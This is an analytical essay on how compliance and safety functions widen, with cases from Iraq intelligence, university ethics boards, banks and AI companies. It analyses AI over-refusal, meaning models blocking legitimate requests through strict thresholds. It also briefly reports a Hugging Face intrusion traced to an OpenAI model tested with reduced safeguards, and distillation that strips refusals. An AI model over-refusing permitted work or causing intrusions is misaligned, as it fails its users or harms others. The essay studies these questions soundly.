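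BASIC (2018), a security research group, reports that Lord Butler's 2004 review in Britain also identified "group think". The Arms Control Association quotes the review's judgement that "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear". The government had published a dossier in September 2002 to support tougher action against Iraq. Butler criticised it for not making clear the warnings of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, about how limited the evidence was. One claim in the dossier was that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. PBS (2004) reported Butler's view that this claim was unclear and should not have appeared in that form, and that people suspected the government had included it because it was eye-catching.

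On intent, however, Butler found "no evidence of deliberate distortion or of culpable negligence". According to RFE/RL, he also found no evidence that the policy concerns of senior JIC members had influenced the assessments, even though the dossier had put the committee under strain. When asked who was to blame, he said no single person was, because it had been a "collective operation".

Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry (2016) had a wider remit. Chilcot described an ingrained belief among British officials and intelligence staff that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological capability, and he accepted that the prime minister, Tony Blair, shared it. IBTimes UK's *Chilcot report* quotes the inquiry as "not questioning Mr Blair's belief" and as finding no evidence that his office improperly influenced the dossier's text. But Blair wrote in his foreword that the intelligence had established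 "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing such weapons, when it had not. He also called Iraq a current and serious threat to British interests, while the JIC saw a threat mainly to the region. According to The Conversation, the charge that Blair lied seems false on this evidence, though he presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

All three inquiries found a strong shared assumption, and neither British one found a deliberate lie. Chilcot went further than Butler by separating two questions that people usually treat as one: whether Blair believed in the weapons, and whether he gave an honest account of how good the evidence was. A leader who sincerely believes a conclusion still deceives people if he knowingly overstates the evidence for it, even if the conclusion turns out to be right.

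The decision to invade is also some evidence of belief, because a leader who knew that Iraq had no weapons would have expected an invasion to expose him. The Independent's *Britain's worst intelligence failure* drew the opposite conclusion from the timing, arguing that the war was urgent for Blair and President Bush because the chief inspector, Hans Blix, was about to remove their main pretext for it. This is possible, but people convinced that Iraq was hiding weapons might also have ignored a clean inspection report. Chilcot's finding about procedure is more useful to a mandate-giver. He identified several occasions when a cabinet committee, and then the full cabinet, should have discussed the policy, and Blair could have allowed those discussions whatever he believed.

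### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that America's most advanced models were dangerous, and called for regulation and independent testing before release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) described a suspicion that the warnings served the companies' own interests. Both companies were preparing to go public and needed capital. An election was also approaching, and companies that describe a danger first have a good chance of shaping the rules for it.

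The critics made different objections. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China, and his adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as military systems that kill people. That could be true even if every executive sincerely fears extinction.

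Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic published its views on the dangers in 2023, which is fairly good evidence that it did not invent its concern for the sake of a share sale, but weaker evidence about why it was so vocal that month.

A pause sets a developer back, so OpenAI's action should count as a step against its own interest. How much it should count depends on how long the pause lasted and whether competitors gained from it. OpenAI had also talked to other developers, including Anthropic and Google, about pausing, and a joint pause would set each company back much less. The call for testing before release is also ambiguous. Testing would restrict the companies that asked for it, but large developers could probably afford it more easily than small competitors.

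The best evidence of private belief is an older email, which Brockman sent to Musk in January 2018. In it he urged more work on safety because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wrote that to a colleague years before OpenAI had a product to sell or shares to list, and it closely matches what the company later told the public. Yet he put it under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool. He appears to have believed in the danger and also seen that a reputation for taking it seriously was useful.

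It is unclear whether all the current executives share that belief. An Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned that September and called for a pause in development. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that the executives were, and the companies used his post to advertise their safety work. An outsider would see much the same thing if the staff were sincere and the managers calculating, or if the whole company were sincere and good at publicity. To distinguish these cases, an investigator would need the executives' messages from that summer, and would want to know whether they had described the risks to their boards in the same terms as to the public.

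People can judge the warnings without settling the motives behind them. In July, Hugging Face traced an intrusion into its systems to an OpenAI model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards, and a victim's own investigation is better evidence of danger than any speech. It also matters who sets the standards afterwards. Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat, told Business Standard that developers often understand their models' weaknesses best and should test them, but that there is a tension when the same company builds a technology and certifies it as safe. Someone who accepts his point could take an AI company's warning seriously and still want somebody else to write the rules.

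## Why do compliance functions keep growing?

A compliance function can grow for years simply because its officers respond sensibly to how organisations assign blame, even if everyone is honest and voices their doubts. An officer who lets a dangerous case through may lose their job, while one who blocks a harmless case will usually hear no more about it.

### When should an officer block?

Suppose an officer thinks that a case has probability p of being harmful. A wrongful block costs the officer O, and a miss, meaning a harmful case that gets through, costs M. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)O, because the case may be harmless, and letting it through has an expected cost of pM. The officer does better by blocking when

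pM > (1 − p)O, or equivalently p > O/(O + M).

If the officer's loss is 1 from a wrongful block (O) and 99 from a miss (M), the officer should block anything with more than a 1% chance of harm. A wrongful block also hurts the student who gets no answer or the customer who loses an account. If the total loss to everyone from a wrongful block is 20, and the loss from a miss is still 99, the right threshold is 20/119, or about 17%. The officer therefore has good reason to block cases between 1% and 17% that everyone else would rather let through.

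The losses in that range can be large. Among 1,000 cases with a 5% chance of harm each, 50 are harmful and 950 are not. The officer loses 950 by blocking them all and 4,950 by letting them all through. For everyone together, blocking them all creates a loss of 19,000 and prevents only 4,950 of harm.

The function keeps growing partly because M rises after every public failure, which makes the officer stricter still. If a scandal raises M to 199, the officer's threshold falls to 0.5%. Little pushes the threshold back up, since the people the officer wrongly blocks don't know one another and often can't prove they were harmless. When clear cases of danger become rare, staff may also start to see danger in milder ones, as people did in experiments by Levari and colleagues.

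An officer can also avoid the choice by asking for another document or a second signature. This makes a miss less likely and shows that the officer took care, while most of the burden falls on the applicant, who has to wait. The department then needs to hire more people to read the extra documents.

By the same formula, an officer can also be too lax. The most an officer can lose is a career, whereas a miss that leads to an epidemic could do far more harm to everyone else. If a miss does 9,900 units of harm overall and a wrongful block does 20, the right threshold is about 0.2%, well below the officer's 1%. Unequal blame should therefore make officers block too many ordinary risks, though they may still block too few catastrophic ones.

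### Do people overlook gradual change?

Somebody above the officer could still stop the growth. A popular explanation for why they don't is that people don't notice slow change. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the best-known experiments on this, but one of its two authors no longer stands by them.

In the first experiment, 76 people, mostly students, approved or rejected estimates of the money in pictures of a jar of pennies. The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14. The other group saw estimates climb by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round eleven. Both groups then saw the same inflated estimates for the last six rounds. Approvers earned 4% of any estimate they accepted, but faced a one-in-ten chance of a check and a $5 penalty if the estimate was more than 10% off. The group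 that saw the slow climb approved 52% of the inflated estimates, while the group that saw the sudden jump approved 24%.

Three more experiments tested possible explanations:

- After twelve rounds, 74 people switched to making their own estimates, with payment for accuracy. Those who had seen the slow climb guessed $11.14 on average, against $10.23 in the other group. Their idea of the jar seemed to have shifted, though nowhere near as far as $14.
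- Of 148 people, about half received a fixed fee whatever they approved. The gap persisted among them, at 31% against 16%.
- When 65 people earned a dollar for every correct verdict, the approval rates were 19% and 3%.

There is now little reason to rely on these results, although they agree with one another. Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators account for the data behind their joint papers, records that she was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that Max Bazerman never had the raw data. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote there that he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the studies, which did not confirm the original result, and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. That May, Harvard ended Gino's employment after a long dispute over alleged data fraud, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca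 Gino*. The allegations concerned other papers, and she denies any misconduct, as Byrne (2025) reported in *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*.

Other experiments have tested whether people's own dishonesty grows by steps, with conflicting results. In one that Big Think described, 60% of people who had been able to cheat for small sums in earlier rounds cheated for $2.50 a problem in the last round, compared with about 30% of people who had no earlier chance to cheat. But *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) reported four experiments in which people were more likely to engage in severe corruption when they got the chance straight away than after minor corrupt acts. None of this work is about officials who enlarge a task in good faith, so even consistent results would be only indirect evidence about compliance departments.

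### How one decision makes the next easier

Small steps can add up to a large change even when everyone notices each one. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Volokh (2003) examined how a decision someone likes can make others more likely to later make one that person opposes. He wanted to replace the metaphor with specific mechanisms, several of which don't require anyone to change their opinions.

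One mechanism is that a first step lowers the cost of the next. In an invented example, a town votes on street cameras. 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent recordings, and 60% want cameras with both. But 30% of each group that wants cameras will vote no as long as the town still has to pay for them. A proposal for the full system would therefore fail with 42% of the vote, while one for the basic cameras passes with 56%. Once the cameras are up, adding the other features costs almost nothing, so the whole 60% votes for them. No one has changed their mind about surveillance, and the voters who wanted only basic cameras have helped bring about the system they opposed.

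The hypothetical screening team came to keep files on users in a similar way. Building a user database from scratch would have required a budget and approval, but the team had already stored the conversations, so sorting them by account took perhaps an afternoon.

Enforcement can also make compliance functions grow. Some people mildly dislike a rule but mind seeing it flouted even more, so they will vote against the rule and then, once it exists, for strict enforcement. A compliance department that asks every customer where their money comes from soon has to decide what to do about customers who don't answer.

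The work needed to apply a rule also matters. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* points out that a nuanced rule may not last if it is hard to administer, because each decision takes effort and complex rules lead to mistakes. The screening team could have judged each virology question separately, but blocking a list of topics took much less work.

Volokh also offers a reason overseers might stay passive even when they notice a change. People have little time, so they sensibly ignore small changes or defer to whoever seems to know the subject, and anyone who fights a small change risks looking petty or extreme. A board member with forty agenda items may notice that a department has added another form and reasonably decide not to spend meeting time on it.

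His examples are mostly hypothetical, and he did not look closely at administrative decisions. He also accepts that a first step can make the next one less likely. But the mechanisms may be more powerful inside an organisation than in the electorates he describes, because a department can often take the next step without asking for approval, while voters get to vote on each one.

### Budgets, careers and past commitments

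A new bureaucracy also creates employees with a stake in its growth. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson made fun of this in a 1955 essay, using figures from the British navy. Between 1914 and 1928 the number of large warships in commission fell from 62 to 20, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. Parkinson thought that officials like having more subordinates, and that they make work for each other. The figures show that a staff can grow while the thing it administers shrinks, although Parkinson was writing satire and ships had become more complicated.

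Managers' pay and rank often depend partly on how many people they manage. A head of compliance who reports that half the department's checks are useless could lose staff, and therefore pay and rank. They are also likely to be blamed if they drop a check and a scandal follows, while hardly anyone loses a job for keeping a check that does nothing.

Researchers have also studied why people keep putting resources into a course of action that is going badly, a pattern called escalation of commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive who divides research money between two parts of a company. Students who had chosen one part themselves, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it the most money the next time. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support for this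 result. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of the wider research, found that personal responsibility for the first decision and money already spent were both associated with more escalation.

Escalation also happens outside the laboratory. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found it in commercial lending. Monitoring lenders more closely and handing decisions to somebody else reduced it. But some lenders resisted marking a borrower as riskier when that would trigger closer monitoring, and then committed further to that borrower. In a working organisation, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) also found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones.

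Escalation probably explains less of the growth in compliance than budgets and blame do. The experiments concern projects that visibly fail, but a compliance department rarely gets such clear evidence of failure. People credit the checks when no disaster happens, and the obvious response to a disaster is to add more checks. Neither result counts against the department, so its managers seldom have a failure to justify.

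### University ethics boards

American universities' ethics boards, known as institutional review boards, started with a mandate that few people would dispute. In 1972 the press revealed that government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left black men with syphilis untreated for forty years to study how the disease progressed. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that required institutions receiving federal health research money to set up boards to protect research subjects.

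By the early 2000s many institutional review boards (IRBs) were also reviewing interviews, surveys and oral history. In *Mission Creep in the IRB World*, a 2006 editorial in Science, C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues argued that this took effort away from dangerous studies and made researchers respect the boards less. They blamed the expansion on vague definitions, rewards for good paperwork rather than good ethical judgement, and exaggerated precautions against lawsuits and shutdowns.

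The fear of a shutdown was realistic. In July 2001 federal regulators suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study. Losing its research programme for even a few days does a university enormous harm, whereas making a historian wait two months for permission to interview a retired steelworker does the review board no harm.

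The spread to history was only partly mandate creep. Federal rules covered research meant to produce "generalizable knowledge", a phrase that a cautious board can apply to almost any scholarship. Many universities had also promised the government that they would apply the rules to all their research, even work without federal money. Where a university's leaders made that promise knowingly, they revised the mandate, which is not creep. But in 2003 the federal oversight office accepted that most oral history fell outside the rules, and many boards kept reviewing it anyway. That looks much more like creep at universities whose leaders had never asked for those reviews.

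Defenders of the boards reply that talking to people can do serious harm, and that researchers are poor judges of their own projects. The Belfast Project at Boston College, which recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, supports them. The interviewees expected the tapes to remain secret until they died, but in 2011 American prosecutors, acting for the British authorities, subpoenaed the recordings for a murder investigation. A sceptical outsider might have asked beforehand whether anyone could guarantee that secrecy. The case is good evidence that some oral history needs scrutiny, but most interviews are far less risky, and a board that reviews all of them has less time for the dangerous ones.

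The government eventually narrowed the mandate with new rules, which it published in January 2017 and most of which universities had to follow from January 2019. The rules exclude oral history, journalism, biography and historical scholarship when the work focuses on the particular people it describes. They also end the annual review of most low-risk studies. Officials had proposed an online tool that would let researchers determine for themselves that a study was exempt, but they dropped it from the final version. Universities may still demand more than the rules require, so a cautious review board can keep most of its old practices if its university allows it.

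### Bank accounts

Banks that fail to watch for money laundering can face huge penalties. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to American charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion. A bank that closes an innocent customer's account loses only the profit on it. If a small firm that sends migrants' wages abroad earns its bank $5,000 a year, and a laundering case involving the firm would cost the bank $5 million, the blocking formula says to close the account when the chance of such a case that year is more than about one in a thousand. Finding out whether the chance is that low may well cost more than $5,000, so closing the account without investigating can be rational.

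The US Treasury calls it "de-risking" when a bank drops whole categories of customers instead of judging them one by one. A 2018 US Government Accountability Office report, based on a survey of banks near the Mexican border, estimated that 80% of them had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016, and that 80% had limited or refused accounts for types of customer they considered high-risk. Banks also have far more to fear from leaving out a report of suspicious activity than from sending a useless one, and the Treasury's financial crimes unit received about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year.

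In its 2023 strategy on de-risking, the Treasury concluded that profitability was the main factor in the closures, though the cost of compliance helps make small accounts unprofitable. It also warned that closing accounts can push money into less regulated channels, where investigators find it harder to trace. When that happens, the closures work against the purpose of the law.

It is also unclear whether the banks exceeded a mandate. Directors may decide which customers a bank serves, and some of them presumably chose to leave whole markets. It would be mandate creep if a compliance department responsible for assessing individual risks gradually came to exclude entire trades without the directors deciding it. Account statistics can't show whether the directors chose to leave a market or the compliance department gradually excluded it.

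Governments have since tried to change the incentives. In August 2025 President Trump ordered American regulators to stop treating a customer's effect on a bank's reputation as a risk, and to act against banks that had closed accounts because of customers' politics, religion or lawful business. That October, the regulators told banks they need not document every decision not to file a suspicious activity report. British banks must normally explain a closure and give 90 days' notice of it, for contracts agreed from 28 April 2026. The order and the British rule make a wrongful closure more expensive for the bank, which raises O in the formula. The guidance on reports only slightly reduces the work of clearing a customer. None of these measures reduces the penalty for a miss, so banks still have a strong reason to close accounts that earn them little.

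### How AI companies differ

AI companies, too, seldom hear from the people they wrongly block, and they also find flat rules cheaper. A company that already scans its users' conversations for one danger can scan for another at little extra cost.

But AI companies have much stronger internal pressure against over-blocking. Unlike a historian, who can't choose another ethics board, a chatbot's user can easily switch to a competitor. Wrongful refusals therefore do some harm to product and sales staff, who usually have more influence than a university's historians do. Checks will probably grow most where they inconvenience people who bring in little money, and shrink where they annoy a large customer. External punishment also differs, because banks answer to laws with a long record of enforcement, while many limits on AI models come from the companies' own policies.

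Headcount is a less reliable measure of how much a compliance function has grown at an AI company than at a university. A university ethics board needs more members or longer meetings to review twice as many studies, but an AI company's safety team can change one setting and have a model refuse twice as many requests the same day. The company's board would see no change in staffing or budget.

The same automation makes mistakes easier to measure. A company can run a sample of past requests through both the old filter and the new one, and ask specialists how many of the newly blocked requests were harmless. This would give it an estimate of O, which ethics boards and banks mostly lack. It would also let the company set a different threshold for each danger. A 0.2% threshold may be right for requests that could help somebody start an epidemic, but a team that applies it to questions about drug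 doses will block many legitimate questions from nurses.

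## Which safety functions at AI companies have widened?

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to the police in the third quarter of 2026, using a monitoring system that it otherwise uses to enforce its rules for ChatGPT users. Its child-safety measures now lead some adults to photograph their faces or passports. Members of an industry safety body have reportedly used it to stop Chinese firms from copying their models. A federal court has accepted that Anthropic's safety limits could compromise American military operations. All four have been or could be called overreach, but we can't call them mandate creep without knowing who decided each change.

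### Reports to the police

Automated systems scan ChatGPT conversations for signs of planned violence, and a small team reviews the flagged conversations and may ban the account. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a long post about mental health, disclosed that the company might also report a user to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. The company did not report self-harm cases, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

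Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that people were incensed. Their objection is understandable because users tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend, and few probably expected a stranger to read them and call the police. Three weeks later OpenAI also narrowed the exemption for self-harm. Altman (2025) announced in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the company would try to reach the parents of a suicidal teenager and, if it could not, would contact the authorities if harm was imminent. He also argued there that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as those with doctors and lawyers.

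OpenAI was considering whether to report users to the police before it told them it might. 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a case from June 2025 in which the company's monitoring system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages might signal real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian authorities. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. A spokesperson later said the messages had not met the threshold for a report, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

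On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. She had got round the ban by opening a second account.

Unlike the invented screening team, the reviewers in June took a doubtful case to the people entitled to decide it. The decision may have been a terrible mistake, but nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed weapons from it. OpenAI's information might have added little to what they knew, or it might have changed how they interpreted the rest.

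After the shooting, politicians and families blamed OpenAI for reporting too little. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned its executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister threatened legislation. On 26 February an OpenAI vice-president, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Solomon that the company would report such an account if it found one today. She explained that the policy had changed "several months ago", before the shooting, according to Malay Mail's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026), but the public seems to have learned of the change only from her letter. The new criteria took more account of users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

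In April, OpenAI set out the looser criteria for all its users in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) and called them "flexible". Harrison Dupré pointed out in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that the post did not mention Tumbler Ridge, although seven lawsuits by victims' families became public the next day. Altman had already apologised publicly for not alerting the police.

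In September British Columbia sued too, alleging that OpenAI had failed to warn the police about conversations it had flagged (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). By the end of October the company was also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (paNOW, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). OpenAI may have good legal reasons for both refusals, but without those records outsiders can't judge whether the messages met the old threshold.

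The figure of 200 referrals comes from an OpenAI post of 30 October, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) examined. In the post, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically if a user seemed to be fixating on violence, and that the company might suspend accounts where this kept happening. ChatGPT would also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. Either rule could easily affect a novelist or a historian. In August 2025 the company had described acting on people who were planning to hurt someone. A sign of fixation is a much lower threshold, although the penalty is also much milder than a visit from the police.

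OpenAI gave no breakdown of the referrals, so nobody outside the company knows how many concerned a real plan. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the company's report for the previous six months. On those figures, OpenAI now volunteers cases to the police more often than governments ask it for users' content.

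Families and a provincial government are suing over a report that OpenAI did not make to the police, which gives the company good reason to lower its threshold for reporting the next doubtful case. Someone the police visit by mistake may never learn why they came. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it considers the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family, but it has not published any estimate of how often such visits happen.

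Reporting users meets the first two conditions of the three-part test because it goes beyond enforcing a company's own rules and it grew by steps. It fails the third because OpenAI's leaders decide what the reviewers may do, ruled on the June case themselves, and, according to O'Leary, adopted the later criteria as company policy. This makes it a revision, though OpenAI told the public about parts of it late. Creep could still occur under the policy, because reviewers who apply flexible criteria can gradually come to treat weaker evidence as imminent danger without anyone changing a rule. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027, and outsiders could begin to check for this if the report includes how many referrals were false alarms.

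### Age checks for adults

For most of ChatGPT's history, OpenAI aimed for the same behaviour with every user. It later added stricter protections for users it knew were under 18, mostly from what they said when they signed up. These protections miss teenagers who lie about their age, and a company can't identify those teenagers without examining adults as well.

In September 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would estimate each user's age from how they used ChatGPT, treat doubtful cases as under 18, and in some cases or countries ask for an identity document. He conceded that this was a "privacy compromise for adults" but called it a worthy trade-off. The system started in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it considered how long an account had existed, when and how the person used it, and the age they had given. Adults wrongly classified as under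 18 could regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company.

OpenAI estimates users' ages so that it can offer more to adults, as well as to protect teenagers by offering them less. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ARY News, noted that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content. In his September post, Altman had already described extending adults' freedom and protecting minors as parts of one policy.

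Adults soon complained that ChatGPT had misclassified them as teenagers, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. OpenAI has not published an error rate, but even a fairly accurate system would flag many adults because there are so many of them. If 900 of every 1,000 users were adults, and the system caught 90% of teenagers but misclassified 5% of adults, it would flag 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the people it flagged would be adults. OpenAI's policy of treating doubtful cases as under 18 raises that share. If the system instead caught 95% of teenagers but misclassified 15% of adults, it would flag 95 teenagers and 135 adults.

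The checks have since become somewhat more demanding. In late 2026, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* listed the general topics a person talks about among the signals used to predict age. The January post had not mentioned topics, though "usage patterns" could have covered them. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a selfie, a government document or, in Italy, both. Most adults placed in the teenagers' version can stay there without verifying their age, but some accounts receive a separate notice requiring verification by a deadline.

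OpenAI has limited the damage to privacy. Persona deletes the document or selfie within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it places in the teen version, so it has a financial reason to correct the mistake when it places an adult there.

OpenAI also introduced identity checks for a reason unrelated to children. Since April 2025 it has required developers to upload an identity document before they can use its advanced models, according to 凤凰网科技's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026), a Chinese technology report. OpenAI said the requirement was meant to prevent unsafe use. The same report describes Anthropic's announcement in June 2026 that it would introduce identity checks for Claude. The reason an adult has to show a passport therefore depends on which rule applied.

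Governments are moving in the same direction. Koh (2026) argued for compulsory age checks in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, published in Singapore's Straits Times. In September 2026 California passed several child-safety laws, including one named after Adam Raine, a boy whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him in taking his own life. This law requires independent child-safety audits, and OpenAI supported it, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*.

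The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would make companies that offer AI companions verify that their users are adults. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that a bill presented as a child-safety measure could impose age checks on nearly every public chatbot, including search assistants and customer-service bots. Congress narrowed the bill, but EFF still objects that it ties verification to people's real identities, for instance through financial records.

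Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* acknowledged that people have used child safety to attack privacy, but questioned whether protecting children has to come at privacy's expense. To some extent it does here, because any system that catches teenagers who lie about their age has to examine adults too, though OpenAI could collect less data.

Age checks satisfy the first two conditions of the test, at least if the original task was to protect users known to be under 18. They fail the third more clearly than the police reports do. OpenAI's chief executive announced the system four months before it started and named its main drawback, which makes it an open revision. It is less certain whether the later additions were open revisions, because a help page doesn't show who approved the use of conversation topics or the compulsory notices.

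### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the non-profit describes its mandate as building trusted ways to share information across industry, government and civil society. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information relevant to safety. The Forum calls the agreement "deliberately narrow". Whatever a member shares must concern one of three things:

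- weaknesses in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

Members who receive the information may use it only for safety and security.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum about Chinese competitors. The competitors were allegedly using distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. A company can legitimately distil its own large model into a cheaper one, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid others to copy their models this way. Bloomberg's sources said the companies wanted to detect attempts that broke their terms of service. The shared information is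 not public, so it is unclear whether it consisted of technical warning signs, customer names or something else.

FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, welcomed the sharing as a strong first step against industrial espionage. That argument is about protecting American companies and their technology, whereas the Forum's own justification is about safety. Six weeks before the Bloomberg report, Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argued that a copy may acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. For example, a copy of a model that programs well could be good at hacking but have learned little of the original's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

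That danger is real, but the Forum's definition covers much more. The abilities it lists as targets include mathematics, general reasoning and interpreting images, which together are most of what customers pay for. Under this definition, almost any successful copying is a safety problem, and stopping it also protects the members' revenue. Copying is also hard to detect, because copiers may ask a model to criticise an argument or explain how it would grade an answer, and the Forum accepts that people have harmless reasons to do the same. A company that looks for copiers will therefore also look at ordinary customers, and might share information about some of them with its competitors.

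One way to separate the two purposes is to ask whether members would still warn one another about a firm that copied a model and reproduced all its safeguards. If they would, they are protecting their products. It would also help to know whether they share the same warnings about American start-ups.

The three-part test gives no clear result here. Large-scale copying through fake accounts could count as unauthorised access, which the agreement covers, but the examples the Forum published in May do not include distillation. Members also set the Forum's mandate, so they can widen it, but Bloomberg named only three of the six, and no public record shows whether Amazon, Meta and Microsoft agreed. The change was a revision if all the members decided to include copying, but creep if the three gradually stretched the word "threat" to cover a commercial problem. The Forum warned in May that vague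 mandates lead participants to share too much unimportant information and too little that is important.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, each side accused the other of overreaching. The government said that Anthropic, a supplier, had used safety rules to gain a hold over military operations, while Anthropic said the government had used a power over supply chains to punish it for its opinions.

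According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That July the company signed a $200 million contract. In September the department insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which the department did not accept. On 4 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent notices under two laws designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars defence contractors from using its technology in their work for the department. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* notes that the label had traditionally been associated with foreign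 adversaries.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military must make operational decisions, but said that his exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". He also argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It is reasonable to distinguish a ban on a whole kind of use from a veto over one attack, but the distinction is harder to maintain in practice. An officer deciding whether a particular drone counted as autonomous would have to interpret the company's policy, and the company might disagree.

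Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down one and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* adds that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation.

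The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but the judges took opposite views of the government's motive. Much of the Washington ruling depends on the phrase "otherwise manipulate", in a law that covers the risk that someone might sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority read the phrase as "arrange, operate, or control", so that it doesn't matter why a supplier limits its product. Anthropic argues that this reading makes a law aimed at hostile foreigners presumptively apply to every government contractor. The worry is plausible, because many software suppliers restrict how customers use their products.

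On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It objected that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026), and complained that he had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The majority had judged any such failings harmless because a hearing would not have changed his mind. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had still not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

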